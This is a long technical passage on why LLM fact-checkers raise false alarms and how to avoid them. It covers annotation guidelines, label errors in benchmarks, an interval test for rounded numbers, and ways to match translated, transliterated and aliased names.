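Measuring false alarms requires correctly labeled examples, which are hard to get. Annotators sometimes disagree about labels because their instructions are vague. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) discusses two sentences that both mention a "Mughal Prime Minister". The sentences contradict each other only if they refer to the same man, and the standard definition of the task doesn't always make clear which person or event an annotator should consider.

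Semnani and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as inconsistent can depend on context. If a claim gives a population of 4.8 million and the evidence gives 5 million, the two may or may not count as inconsistent, depending on whether rounding is allowed. A phrase like "a few years" is also hard to compare with an exact number. They wrote explicit guidelines for such cases and told annotators to follow them closely.

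Their published examples show how fine the distinctions can be. Wikipedia's article on the New York subway equates the 5-cent fare of 1904 with $2 in 2023 money, while another article gives $1.70. This pair is labelled "not enough information", because the first figure may be rounded. But the two dates given for the first decipherable Egyptian sentence are labelled "inconsistent". A gap of about 18% in a sum of money therefore doesn't count as a contradiction, while a gap of about ten years in an approximate date almost five thousand years ago does. Both decisions are defensible, but without written rules a careful annotator could easily have made the opposite choice in either case.

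Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. De Marneffe and colleagues compared their contradiction labels for one dataset with those of the US standards agency NIST and got a high kappa of 0.81. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* reports a kappa of 0.73 for the summaries in FINAL, from a sample of 150 that two annotators reviewed independently. They agreed on 88% of the suspected errors. A single person annotated most of the other examples.

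FINAL also rechecked 500 summaries that had been labelled consistent. It found errors in 128 and dropped another 88 as undecidable, so only 284 kept their label. It also dropped 93 summaries from the inconsistent group. Under the old labels, a perfect checker would have appeared to have a false-alarm rate of 26%, because it would have flagged the 128 summaries with errors.

In one of the dropped summaries, the astronaut Chris Hadfield leaves the International Space Station, but the source text reads only "the time came for his departure", so he may or may not have left by then. Dropping such examples makes a test set more reliable but also easier than daily use, where a checker would still have to handle cases like them. The 181 dropped examples were 11% of the total.

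Even a correct label can depend on which evidence the annotator saw. FEVEROUS is a widely used set of claims for testing fact checkers on Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in it contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. An annotator who was given another article as evidence could have labelled these claims "refuted".

#### What label errors did to model scores

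*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), a study of older models, shows how badly such labels can distort results. The researchers took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had a group of LLMs label them again. Where the LLMs disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the example without seeing either label.

| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
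|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, 46% of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. With corrected labels, GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, moving it from third place to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on data from the same four sources, fell from second to eighth. It may have learned to repeat some of the labelling errors.

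However, this method favours the LLMs. The researchers changed a label only when the group of models disagreed with it, so every correction moved the labels towards the group's answers. GPT-4 was in that group, but its role in choosing the corrections does not fully explain the improvement, because GPT-4o was not in the group and its AUROC still rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The method also missed any mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared.

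The reviewers agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples at first, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Untrained crowd workers, who labelled a different selection, had a kappa of only 0.07, barely better than chance. Nahum and colleagues' results are a good reason to pay for fewer labels from people who can discuss their disagreements, rather than many from people working separately.

### A model guideline

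The guideline below is for a checker that helps editors find factual errors. Graders could allow a wider range for numbers, and auditors would need stricter rules.

The first step is to read the text around both statements and decide whether they concern the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense. Showing that both describe the same event takes less evidence when the event can happen only once, such as a person's death, than when it happens every week. The statements can then be compared using the table row that fits.

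| Difference | No contradiction | Contradiction | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One figure is a correct rounding of the other: 4.8 million and 5 million | Two exact figures for the same quantity differ, even by one | The figures may use different definitions, or one is too vague to compare, such as "a few years" and "six years" |
| Names | Both names refer to the same thing: Bangkok and Krung Thep Maha Nakhon | The names refer to different things and only one can be right: Bangkok and Phuket as the capital of Thailand | The names could be variants, or could belong to two people or things |
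| Dates | The statements describe different times: a city's population in 2010 and in 2020 | The same one-time event has two incompatible dates, or the same quantity has two values for the same date | A value that changes over time has no date |
| Attributions | Two people hold different views, or someone's belief differs from the facts | Two texts give incompatible accounts of what the same person said on one occasion | The speaker or the subject of the opinion is missing |

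"Not enough information" is the right answer when a missing detail would decide the case and the checker can't find it. It should not count as a contradiction, and an annotator who chooses it should write down what is missing. If the missing detail couldn't change the verdict, the annotator should give a definite answer. For example, an undated claim that Phuket is the capital of Thailand is wrong for any recent year, so the annotator doesn't need the date to judge it.

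Before labelling a full test set, two people should apply the guideline separately to the same small sample from their own material. Each disagreement then becomes a new rule or a new example in the table.

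## Numbers: rounding, precision and units

A written number usually stands for a range of values. When an article gives a country's population as 5 million, readers understand that the true figure could be 4.8 million. A model raises a false alarm over rounding when it compares the digits of two figures and ignores how precise each one is.

None of the five worked examples in CLAIRE's prompt compares two numbers, although more than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues confirmed in WikiCollide are numerical. Simple arithmetic can settle many of these cases.

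### The interval test

The test replaces each figure with the range of values that a writer could have rounded to it. If the two ranges overlap, both figures could be roundings of the same value, so they don't contradict each other.

1. Extract the value, the unit and the quantity measured from the claim and from the evidence. If the quantities differ, stop, because the figures aren't about the same thing.
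2. Find each figure's rounding step, *u*, which is the unit to which the writer rounded. For 4.8 million it is 0.1 million.
3. Treat each figure *x* as the interval from *x* − *u*/2 to *x* + *u*/2.
4. Convert both intervals to the same unit.
5. Flag the claim only if the intervals don't overlap.

If figures *a* and *b* are in the same unit and have rounding steps *u* and *v*, their intervals overlap when *a* and *b* differ by no more than (*u* + *v*)/2.

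The table applies this to two pairs of figures from Semnani and colleagues, with a more precise variant of each. The dollar amounts are New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904, adjusted for inflation to 2023.

| First figure | Second figure | Intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 million | 5 million | 4.75–4.85 and 4.5–5.5 million | Compatible |
| 4.8 million | 5.0 million | 4.75–4.85 and 4.95–5.05 million | Contradiction |
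| $1.7 | $2 | $1.65–1.75 and $1.50–2.50 | Compatible |
| $1.7 | $2.00 | $1.65–1.75 and $1.995–2.005 | Contradiction |

The zero in "5.0 million" shows that the writer rounded to the nearest 100,000, which rules out 4.8 million. WikiCollide's annotators left the original pair of fares undecided, and the pair is compatible under the interval test, so the checker shouldn't flag it in either case.

The fares also show why the first step is necessary. The article with the $1.7 figure also values the same 5-cent fare in 1948 at $0.63. The intervals for $2 and $0.63 are far apart, but one figure is converted from 1904 money and the other from 1948 money. A checker that compared them would raise a false alarm.

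The test's result can depend on whether intervals that only touch count as overlapping. Suppose one article dates an event to 1904 and another to 1905. With a step of one year, the intervals are 1903.5 to 1904.5 and 1904.5 to 1905.5, which touch. If touching counts as overlapping, the test will pass every pair of whole numbers that differ by one.

Company reports in XBRL, a format that software can read, may give the same figure twice, to the nearest million in the text and to the nearest thousand in a table. XBRL International's *Handling Duplicate Facts in XBRL and Inline XBRL 1.0* (2025) recommends checking whether the ranges of values that could have produced the two rounded figures overlap. These ranges include their endpoints because rounding conventions differ, and 2,500 can round to either 2,000 or 3,000. But two figures with the same stated precision must be identical, so 2,000 and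 3,000 conflict if both are rounded to the nearest thousand, even though their ranges meet at 2,500. A fact checker that compares ranges also needs this rule.

With more than two sources, the checker has to compare every pair. A population of 5 million is compatible with both 4.8 million and 5.3 million, but those two figures contradict each other.

### Finding the rounding step

In XBRL, a setting called "decimals" gives the precision of each number. In a draft of its Calculations 1.1 standard, XBRL International (2022) uses the example of 5,000 with decimals set to −3, meaning that the company rounded to the nearest thousand. The original value could be anything from 4,500 to 5,500, whereas a figure marked as exact represents only the value shown.

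Ordinary text has no such setting, so a checker has to infer the rounding step from the digits. The last digit counts hundreds of thousands in 4.8 million and single units in 2,111,578. Zeros at the end of a number are ambiguous. A writer who gives a town "12,000 residents" may have rounded to the nearest thousand, hundred or ten, or the town may have exactly 12,000.

A cautious checker can test whether two figures are compatible using both the largest and the smallest plausible rounding step. It accepts the result if both tests agree and answers "not enough information" if they don't. For example, 12,000 residents and 12,400 residents are compatible if the first figure is rounded to the nearest thousand, but not if it is rounded to the nearest hundred. Nearby figures can help identify the rounding step. If the same table lists two other towns with 8,412 and 9,077 residents, the 12,000 is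 probably an exact count.

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a system with the most lenient rounding rule. It translates a numerical claim into a database query, runs it, and passes the claim if "the query result rounds to the text value", with any number of significant digits. A count of 4,812,337 would therefore support 5 million, 4.8 million and 4.81 million. AggChecker still found errors in about a third of the 53 articles used to test it, so a checker can accept every correct rounding and still find real mistakes.

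A rounding step of 100 makes the interval for 100 too wide. It runs from 50 to 150, so "100 people injured" would be compatible with a count of 60. AggChecker's rule is stricter at the lower end because, to one significant digit, 60 stays 60 and only counts from 95 to 149 round to 100. A checker that uses intervals can apply the same lower limit by starting the interval for 100 at 95.

Some figures are truncated instead of rounded. For example, people stay 29 until their thirtieth birthday. The XBRL standard has a separate mode for truncated figures, in which 5,000 covers everything from 5,000 up to, but not including, 6,000. The software has to use the same mode for a whole report.

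### Units and calculated figures

Converting a rounded figure can make it look more precise than it is. Ten miles is 16.09 km, and a checker that compared this number with 15.6 km would find a clear difference. But if the writer rounded to the nearest mile, "ten miles" could mean anything from 9.5 to 10.5 miles, or about 15.3 to 16.9 km, which is compatible with 15.6 km. The checker should therefore work out how coarsely the figure was rounded before converting it.

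Rounding can also make correct totals look wrong. Suppose two departments spend 1.4 million euros each, or 2.8 million together. Rounded to the nearest million, the accounts show 1 + 1 = 3. According to XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*, the older standard effectively required rounded figures to add up exactly, which often led to reported inconsistencies in sums like this one.

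The newer standard, XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2024), handles rounded figures better. Under the 2022 draft, software adds the intervals that the rounded figures represent instead of the printed numbers. Each of the two departments spent between 0.5 and 1.5 million euros, so the total must lie between 1 and 3 million. The reported total of 3 million represents 2.5 to 3.5 million, which overlaps with that range.

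Ramanan and Warren, who edited a guide to adopting the new standard, expect it to produce fewer false warnings, but they give no figures. They also warn that some will remain, because a report may leave out one of the items in a total. The test gets weaker as sums get longer. If a total has 20 items, each rounded to the nearest thousand, rounding alone could make the sum wrong by up to 10,000, so a real error of 5,000 could go unnoticed.

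The same method works for division. XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026) describes a rule for American company reports that tests whether a ratio, such as an amount per share, fits the rounded figures behind it. Suppose a company reports a profit of $12 million and has 5 million shares, both rounded to the nearest million. Dividing these figures gives $2.40 a share, but the true result could be anywhere from $2.09 (11.5/5.5) to $2.78 (12.5/4.5). A reported $2.60 a share is therefore consistent with both figures.

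### Percentage tolerances

Accepting any difference below a fixed percentage ignores how precise the figures are, although it is simpler. A 5% tolerance accepts 4.8 million and 5.0 million even though they contradict each other. It also rejects $1.7 and $2, which are consistent because $1.7 rounds to $2.

No single percentage tolerance works for both populations and years. The tolerance must be at least 4% to accept 4.8 million as a match for 5 million, but 4% of 1904 is 76 years. It must be below about 0.05% to catch a one-year error in a date around 1904.

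The verdict can depend on the unit. 11°C is 10% higher than 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 51.8°F and 50°F, a difference of 3.6%. Comparing intervals avoids this problem, because two intervals that overlap in Celsius also overlap in Fahrenheit.

A wide tolerance also lets guesses count as correct. Devasier and colleagues hid the numbers in claims about OECD statistics and asked a small Qwen3 model to supply them from memory. They counted an answer as correct if it lay between *v*/(1 + *p*) and *v*(1 + *p*), where *v* is the true value and *p* is the tolerance. The model gave the exact value for 2.0% of the claims. It scored 24.4% with *p* set to 0.5, and 47.1% with *p* set to 2, which accepts anything from a third of the true value to three times the true value.

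A percentage tolerance makes more sense for independent estimates. If two groups use different methods to estimate the size of a crowd, they might get 48,000 and 51,300. Neither figure is a rounding of the other, but both could be reasonable. The acceptable gap depends on the methods, so someone who knows them should set the limit.

### Vague expressions

A phrase like "a few years" has no rounding step, so a team can instead give it two ranges. The narrow range covers values that almost everyone would accept, perhaps three to five years, and the wide range covers every plausible use, perhaps two to nine years. An exact figure inside the narrow range, such as four years, is compatible with the phrase. A figure outside the wide range, such as 40 years, contradicts it, and anything in between, such as six years, is labelled "not enough information". These limits are a matter of judgement, but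 the checker will at least apply them consistently.

Other expressions limit a number on one side only. "Nearly 5 million" means a little less than 5 million, so it conflicts with 5.2 million even though plain "5 million" would not. "More than 50" has no upper limit, so strictly it is compatible with 5,000. But few writers would describe 5,000 that way, so a team using the looser definition of contradiction might set an upper limit.

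"About" makes little difference before a round number, because readers already expect some rounding. It widens the range when the number is more precise, so "about 47" could reasonably describe 45.

### Telling the model to accept rounding

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt allowing minor rounding differences, as Devasier and colleagues did for Llama 3.3. Qwen3 wrote their claims from OECD data. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 then judged 103,880 of these, with the underlying data provided each time. The table shows their verdicts after the prompt was changed.

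| | Llama 3.3: true | Llama 3.3: false | Llama 3.3: not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3: true** | 87,517 | 579 | 4,695 |
| **Qwen3: false** | 4,679 | 441 | 339 |
| **Qwen3: not enough information** | 1,683 | 33 | 3,914 |

Llama 3.3 labeled 1.0% of the claims false, and Qwen3 labeled 5.3% false. Rounding caused most of Qwen3's "false" labels, so it probably led Qwen3 to reject over 2,700 of its own claims. Llama 3.3 accepted 86% of the claims that Qwen3 labeled false.

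Devasier and colleagues published no results for the original prompt, so their study doesn't show how much the new instruction helped. It also doesn't show whether the instruction made the models miss real errors, because all of these claims were meant to be true. The researchers later created false claims by multiplying numbers by factors such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2, but even a very lenient checker should notice errors that large. Their examples of altered years were off by two to six years, not by one.

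This dataset contains only claims that both models accepted, and that filtering removed many of the rounded figures that cause false alarms. A checker could therefore do well on the dataset and still reject rounded numbers in ordinary text.

The phrase "minor rounding differences" also leaves the model to decide what is minor. A more specific instruction would be: "Two figures conflict only if no single value could be rounded to both." This wording is untested. A program that calculates the range of values that round to each figure would at least apply the rule consistently.

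### When one unit matters

A checker that ignores small differences can miss real errors. Nearly a quarter of WikiCollide's real contradictions are off by one unit, and many of these are dates or years in historical articles. The interval test catches a one-year error as long as it requires figures of the same precision to be identical.

Some differences of one unit are harmless for reasons other than rounding. A person born in 1902 could be 33 or 34 in 1936, so a checker that knows only the year of birth should accept both ages. Durations can also differ by one, depending on whether the first day is counted. A festival that runs from Monday to Friday lasts five days, but Friday is four days after Monday.

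The date of the first decipherable Egyptian sentence is a harder case. WikiCollide's annotators labelled two dates for it, the 28th century BC and "c. 2690 BC", as inconsistent. The 28th century BC ended in 2701 BC, so the dates are compatible if "c." allows for an error of at least 11 years. A third article puts the sentence in the "28th or 27th century". A team has to decide how much leeway "c." gives before labelling such cases.

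### What graders accept

Programs that grade AI models' answers also need rules for numbers. SimpleQA, the test set on which SimpleQA Verified is based, uses a grading prompt that requires an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 4.8 million, 4.83 million is accepted but 5 million is rejected. AggChecker instead treats the database value as exact, so a value of 4.8 million supports a claim of 5 million but not one of 4.83 million. The interval test accepts both claims because it uses the precision of the claim as well as that of the reference value.

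The SimpleQA rule is strict when the reference is an exact count, so the answer about Edinburgh Castle failed under the older prompt because it was off by 46 visitors.

Some newer prompts are much more lenient. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) study ways to make a language model forget chosen facts without damaging its other knowledge. They use a second model to judge what the first one still knows. For facts the first model should remember, they prompt the judge to reject a number only if it has the "wrong order of magnitude, or a substantially different ballpark". The table compares examples from their prompts with the results of the interval test.

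| Reference answer | Model's answer | Grading prompt | Interval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 73.5 seconds | Accept | Compatible |
| Approximately 50 kg | 47.5 kg | Accept | Compatible |
| 109 metres | 109.7 metres | Accept | Contradiction |
| Mach 6.70 | Mach 6.72 | Accept | Contradiction |
| 32,001 feet | 32,003 feet | Accept | Contradiction |
| 10 km | 15 km | Reject | Depends on the rounding step |
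| 9:32 AM | 9:31 AM | Reject | Contradiction |

The interval test is stricter in the middle three rows because 109.7 rounds to 110, not 109, and the other two pairs give different values at the same precision. The prompt's leniency suits its purpose, since a model that answers "Mach 6.72" has clearly learned something about the flight. But an editor might want to know if two encyclopedia articles gave 6.70 and 6.72 for the same flight.

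The Mach numbers also show a limit of the interval test. According to the prompt, authoritative sources give both values, depending on the atmospheric conditions they assume. If so, the difference comes from those assumptions rather than from rounding, and may be harmless. A checker would need to find out how each source calculated its figure.

A grading prompt can also be too strict for fact checking. The prompt for facts the model should have forgotten doesn't count "about a minute" as a match for 73 seconds, because anyone could have guessed it. A fact checker that used the same rule would raise a false alarm, because "about a minute" doesn't contradict 73 seconds.

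### Rules for different kinds of number

A checker needs different rules for different kinds of number. Even the lenient prompt treats 9:31 as wrong when the answer is 9:32, although it accepts an altitude that is off by two feet.

| Kind of number | How to compare | Compatible | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Use the interval test, converting units if necessary | 10 miles and 16 km | 4.8 kg and 5.0 kg |
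| Count | Require exact agreement if both figures are exact; otherwise use the interval test | 2,111,578 visitors and 2.1 million | Three lifetime bans and four |
| Date | Treat each date as a period and check whether the periods overlap | 1936 and May 1936 | 1904 and 1905 for the same one-time event |
| Identifier | Ignore differences in formatting, then require the same characters | Phone numbers 555-0142 and 555 0142 | Flight 107 and Flight 108 for the same journey |

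The same number can belong to different categories. In "1,900 people", 1,900 is a count and may be rounded, but in "the year 1900" it is a date. The model therefore has to classify each number before it is compared. For example, a checker should not accept "Boeing 737" as a rounded "Boeing 747", even though the numbers differ by less than 2%, because they identify different aircraft models.

Identifiers can also look different and mean the same thing. Peleg and colleagues' prompt accepts "STS-107" for a space shuttle's "28th flight" because STS-107 is the official name of that mission, so comparing 107 with 28 would make no sense. Chemical formulas also need their own rules. Two Wikipedia articles write the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄. Both contain the same atoms in the same numbers, and WikiCollide's annotators didn't count the different order as an inconsistency.

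A sensible design has the language model read the text and an ordinary program do the arithmetic. For each figure, the model returns the value, unit, quantity, kind of number and likely rounding step, and the program applies the matching rule. AggChecker similarly uses a statistical model to work out which database query a sentence describes and a fixed rule to compare the query's result with the claim.

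The program can still be wrong if the model extracts the wrong quantity or unit. Each flag should therefore show the editor the original sentences, the extracted details and the two intervals. If the unit is missing and the context doesn't supply it, the checker should return "not enough information".

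## Names: translations, transliterations and aliases

Suppose a claim gives a band's first album as "DoriMusu 1" and the evidence gives it as "Dreams 1". These are the Japanese and English titles of the same album, but a model that takes them for two albums will report a contradiction, because a band can have only one first album. Arithmetic is enough to show that 4.8 million and 5 million are compatible, but to match these titles the model needs to know that they name the same album, and that fact appears in neither text.

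### Kinds of name variant

| Kind | Example | What can show that the names match |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "Song is Universal" and "Universal Song" | The title in the original language |
| Transliteration | Abd al-Rahman and Abdurrahman | Spelling rules, or a list of known spellings |
| Official foreign-language name | Großes Verdienstkreuz mit Stern and Knight Commander's Cross | The issuing body's own English name |
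| Abbreviation | Havin Bank Limited and Havin Bank Ltd | A list of common abbreviations |
| Alternative notation | Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄ | The rules of the notation |
| Alias, such as a former name or stage name | Burj Khalifa and Burj Dubai | A list of aliases |

*Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) defines transliteration as "the process of converting the script", for example from Arabic to Latin letters. Transliteration roughly keeps the sound of a name, whereas translation keeps its meaning. Languages spell the same sounds differently, so one name can have several Latin spellings. For example, Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish (Huyut, 2026, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*).

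Two names that differ by a few letters may belong to the same organisation or to different ones. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested models on pairs like "Havin Bank Limited" and "Havin Bank Ltd", which match, and "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co.", which don't. On average, LLMs wrongly matched 92% fewer pairs than the best program that compared only letters and words, and they found 11% more of the true matches. The test covered street addresses and organisations' names in the Latin alphabet. It left out personal names because many of those on the sanctions list are transliterations.

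Both formulas are for chrysoberyl, the mineral from WikiCollide. According to the dataset's explanation, one is the alphabetical form and the other the standard form. Counting atoms would match them, but it would also match different substances such as ethanol and dimethyl ether, which both have the formula C₂H₆O.

### Official names that aren't literal translations

In Bayer's experiment, GPT-5 rejected "Knight Commander's Cross" because it translated the German title word for word and treated the result as the award's English name. To avoid this error, the checker needed to look up the English name; better knowledge of German would not have helped.

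Titles of films and songs cause the same problem. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* that the Korean title of the film *Night at the Museum* means "The Museum is Alive". The Korean title of the song "White Army, Black Baron" means "The Red Army Is the Strongest", so the two titles even name different armies.

Lee and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o used the accepted name when it translated short English questions. They then added the name from Wikidata, a free database that stores the names of people and things in many languages.

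| Target language | GPT-4o alone | With the name from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| German | 43% | 85% |
| Japanese | 43% | 90% |
| Korean | 35% | 90% |

This was a translation test, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a lookup would prevent in fact checking. The organisers also supplied the correct Wikidata entry for each name, which a fact checker would have to find itself.

The model sometimes did not use the name given in its prompt. For "White Army, Black Baron", the prompt included the accepted Korean title, but the model translated the English words literally. It corrected the title when the researchers had it review its own translation. But this review slightly lowered name accuracy in six of the ten languages tested, so it is a weak safeguard. A program that compares both names with the database entry would be more dependable.

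### A prompt that calls for false alarms

Two of the worked examples in CLAIRE's prompt each concern one thing with two names, but the prompt scores them differently. It gives a low inconsistency score to Bangkok and Krung Thep Maha Nakhon, and a high one to "Song is Universal" and "Universal Song", which each appear as the winner of the same Korean music award in 2010. CLAIRE would therefore flag the two song titles as inconsistent, but not the two city names.

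According to the prompt, the titles probably belong to the same song, so the high score conflicts with the prompt's definition of an inconsistency, which requires a document that directly contradicts the claim. A high score would make sense if the titles probably belonged to different songs, because the claim and the evidence would then name different winners.

One possible cause is that the prompt defines the score in two ways. In one place, a middling score can mean either uncertainty or a "partial conflict". In another, the score is the model's confidence that the claim is inconsistent. The model might treat two translations of a title as a partial conflict in wording, even when it is confident that both statements are true. Asking only for the probability of a real contradiction would make this confusion less likely.

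The song example may affect more than song titles, because the prompt later instructs the model to support its reasoning with relevant examples and specifically mentions translations. Semnani and colleagues didn't test CLAIRE without the example, so its effect is unknown. A team could measure it by collecting claims that differ from the evidence only in a translated name, then running the checker on them once with the original example and once with the example's score changed to 0.1. The test should also include pairs of names that belong to different things, in case the change makes the model too lenient.

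Other prompts handle name variants more clearly. The short-answer grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) accepts aliases, abbreviations and "equivalent named entities", but not "merely related entities" or answers that are broader or narrower than the correct one. The model can also answer "ambiguous", which is useful when it can't tell whether two names match.

Even a clear instruction about name variants doesn't always work. Huyut gave three open models a bank's written policy for deciding whether a customer was a person on a sanctions list. Under the policy, differences in spelling, transliteration and word order do not make a different name. One model, Gemma 4 31B, still wrongly cleared 17 of 1,097 listed people, and in 11 of these cases it had judged the names to be different. Another, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, wrongly cleared 24, but in 17 of these cases its decision contradicted its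 own assessment of the name and date. A simple program could catch such contradictions by comparing the two.

### Names in other scripts

Models can be much worse at recognising a person's other names in a less familiar script. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names, each matching a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They also paired names of different people, who usually had the same occupation. They asked models in Marathi, an Indian language, whether the two names belonged to the same person, and wrote the names in either Latin letters or Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi.

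| Model | Same person recognised: Devanagari / Latin | Different people told apart: Devanagari / Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5% / 35.1% | 99.8% / 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% / 96.6% | 25.2% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.3% / 40.1% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 75.2% / 82.0% | 65.6% / 73.9% |

Qwen and Mistral usually answered that the names belonged to different people, and Gemma usually answered that they belonged to the same person. A team that tested only pairs of names for the same person would therefore choose Gemma, although in Devanagari it wrongly matched three in four pairs of names for different people. These models are fairly small and old, so current ones may do better, but a test of any model needs both kinds of pair.

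Much of Qwen's problem was a badly placed threshold. Its scores contained most of the information needed to match names, but its yes-or-no answers did not reflect it. On 120 pairs set aside for testing, it recognised only 6% of the matching names in Devanagari. Adding a constant to its scores, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a match, raised this to 81%, but also raised the share of different people that it merged from about 1% to 5%.

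Automatically converting names to Latin letters didn't reliably help. None of the five methods that Gopal and colleagues tried produced a person's established Latin spelling for more than 4.5% of names. When the researchers used the established spelling instead, the models did as well as on the original Latin pairs. Looking up a spelling is therefore better than generating one.

Translating the whole text has a similar weakness. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) translated questions into English, had a model answer them and translated the answers back. Accuracy was poor, apparently because the translation software handled names badly. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) added only the subject's English name to questions in other languages. Models then recalled more facts correctly and answered more consistently across languages. Neither study tested a fact checker,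 but both suggest that a checker working with foreign-language evidence should keep the original name and add the established English one beside it.

Unfamiliar spellings can also prevent a checker from finding evidence. In Huyut's study, a program that searched for similar spellings found every listed person whose customer record had the exact name, but only 69% of those whose record had a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name. Adding a search based on numerical representations of the names raised the 69% to 74%. A fact checker with this gap would miss evidence more often than it would raise false alarms.

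### One name, several people

The opposite mistake is to treat two people as one because they share a name. A search for the Jonathan Browning born in 1859 finds his father, the gunsmith, and a businessman of the same name born in 1959, whose birth year looks like a typing error for 1859. The original article identifies its Jonathan as a half-brother of the gun designers John and Matthew Browning. None of the evidence gave the half-brother's birth year, so WikiCollide's annotators chose "not enough information".

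A name can be the subject of a claim, as with Browning's birth, or the answer, as with the capital of Thailand. The kind of mistake that causes a false alarm depends on whether the name is the subject or the answer.

| Mistake | The name is the subject | The name is the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One thing with two names, treated as two | Missed contradiction | False alarm |
| Two things with one name or similar names, treated as one | False alarm | Missed contradiction |

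If a team responds to complaints about translated titles by telling the model to accept any similar name as a match, the model may raise more false alarms about people.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes using records from sanctions lists and other public registers. In one pair, two men named Khalid Mehmood appear on a Pakistani list of banned people. They have different fathers and national identity numbers, but an older rule-based program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

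That program rejected only 0.6% of the true matches, but it merged 62% of the pairs that were different. GPT-4o rejected 0.9% and merged 4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 8% and merged 3%. The merge percentages are calculated from the published results. All the language models had the same basic instructions, which were that name variations are common and that missing information is not evidence of a difference.

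These figures probably make the task look easier than it is for a fact checker. The records often included birth dates or identity numbers, which ordinary sentences rarely do. A third of the pairs in the full dataset were matches that followed automatically from another match. Fewer than 4% of pairs compared a Latin name with one in another script, and many of the language models' errors occurred in those pairs.

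Treating two people with the same name as one can also hide errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a generated biography of Dick Hanley that combined facts about an American football figure and a swimmer. The biography got a perfect *FActScore* because Wikipedia supported each fact separately, even though the combined person didn't exist. Checking one fact at a time can't catch this unless the system also records which Dick Hanley each passage describes.

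### What alias lists can do

*What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) tested alias lists on question-answering programs. The usual grading method marked "Tim Cook" wrong if the only accepted name for Apple's chief executive was "Timothy Donald Cook". The researchers added aliases from Wikipedia and Freebase, an older database of facts, and regraded the same answers.

| Question set | Marked correct before | Marked correct with aliases | Changed verdicts judged right |
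|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.9% | 54.7% | 50 of 50 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 36.4% | 48 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 18.9% | 19.6% | 47 of 50 |

The last column is from a manual check of 50 answers per set whose verdicts had changed from wrong to right. The gain was largest for TriviaQA, where 93% of answers are names of people or things. Alias lists therefore removed some false "wrong" verdicts with little downside. An LLM grader would probably have recognised "Tim Cook" without a list, so the gain today may be smaller for famous names and larger for obscure ones.

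The lists worked less well when Si and colleagues used them to find training passages. For SQuAD, 16 of 50 added examples were wrong. In one, the database had "France" as an alias of Paris. In another, the question was about the nickname of Everton football club, and the listed alias was "Everton F.C.", which is the club's name but not its nickname.

Alias lists also need updating. *CFMatch* (2024) gives the example of a 2016 test set that accepts only "Burj Khalifa" as the name of the world's tallest building, although people also call it Khalifa Tower or Burj Dubai. Its grading system can fetch current aliases from Wikidata, but this step is optional because it takes extra computation.

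### Identify the subject before checking the claim

A checker can avoid many of these errors by settling who or what each name refers to before it looks for a contradiction.

1. Link each name to a specific person or thing. Use the original sentence and its surroundings, because the extracted fact may have lost the relevant detail. If Wikidata has an entry, record its number.
2. Look up the aliases. If both names belong to the same entry, treat them as equivalent. If a name belongs to several entries, keep all of them as candidates.
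3. Compare other properties, such as dates, places, occupations and relatives, to choose between the candidates.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence only if both concern the same person or thing. If this remains unclear, answer "not enough information".

The third step must leave out the property that the claim is about. If a checker used birth years to decide whether two texts describe the same Jonathan Browning, it would treat every wrong birth year as evidence of another person and never find an error. Family relationships work better. Similarly, the award can't show that "Song is Universal" and "Universal Song" are the same song, because the claim is about who won it, so the checker needs other evidence, such as the performer or the Korean title.

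| Claim and evidence | What settles the identity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand's capital is Bangkok, or Krung Thep Maha Nakhon | An alias list has both names for one city | No contradiction |
| Karo received the Knight Commander's Cross, or the Großes Verdienstkreuz mit Stern | The German government's English name for the award | No contradiction |
| "Song is Universal", or "Universal Song", won the award | The performer or the Korean title | No contradiction if these match, a contradiction if they show two songs, otherwise not enough information |
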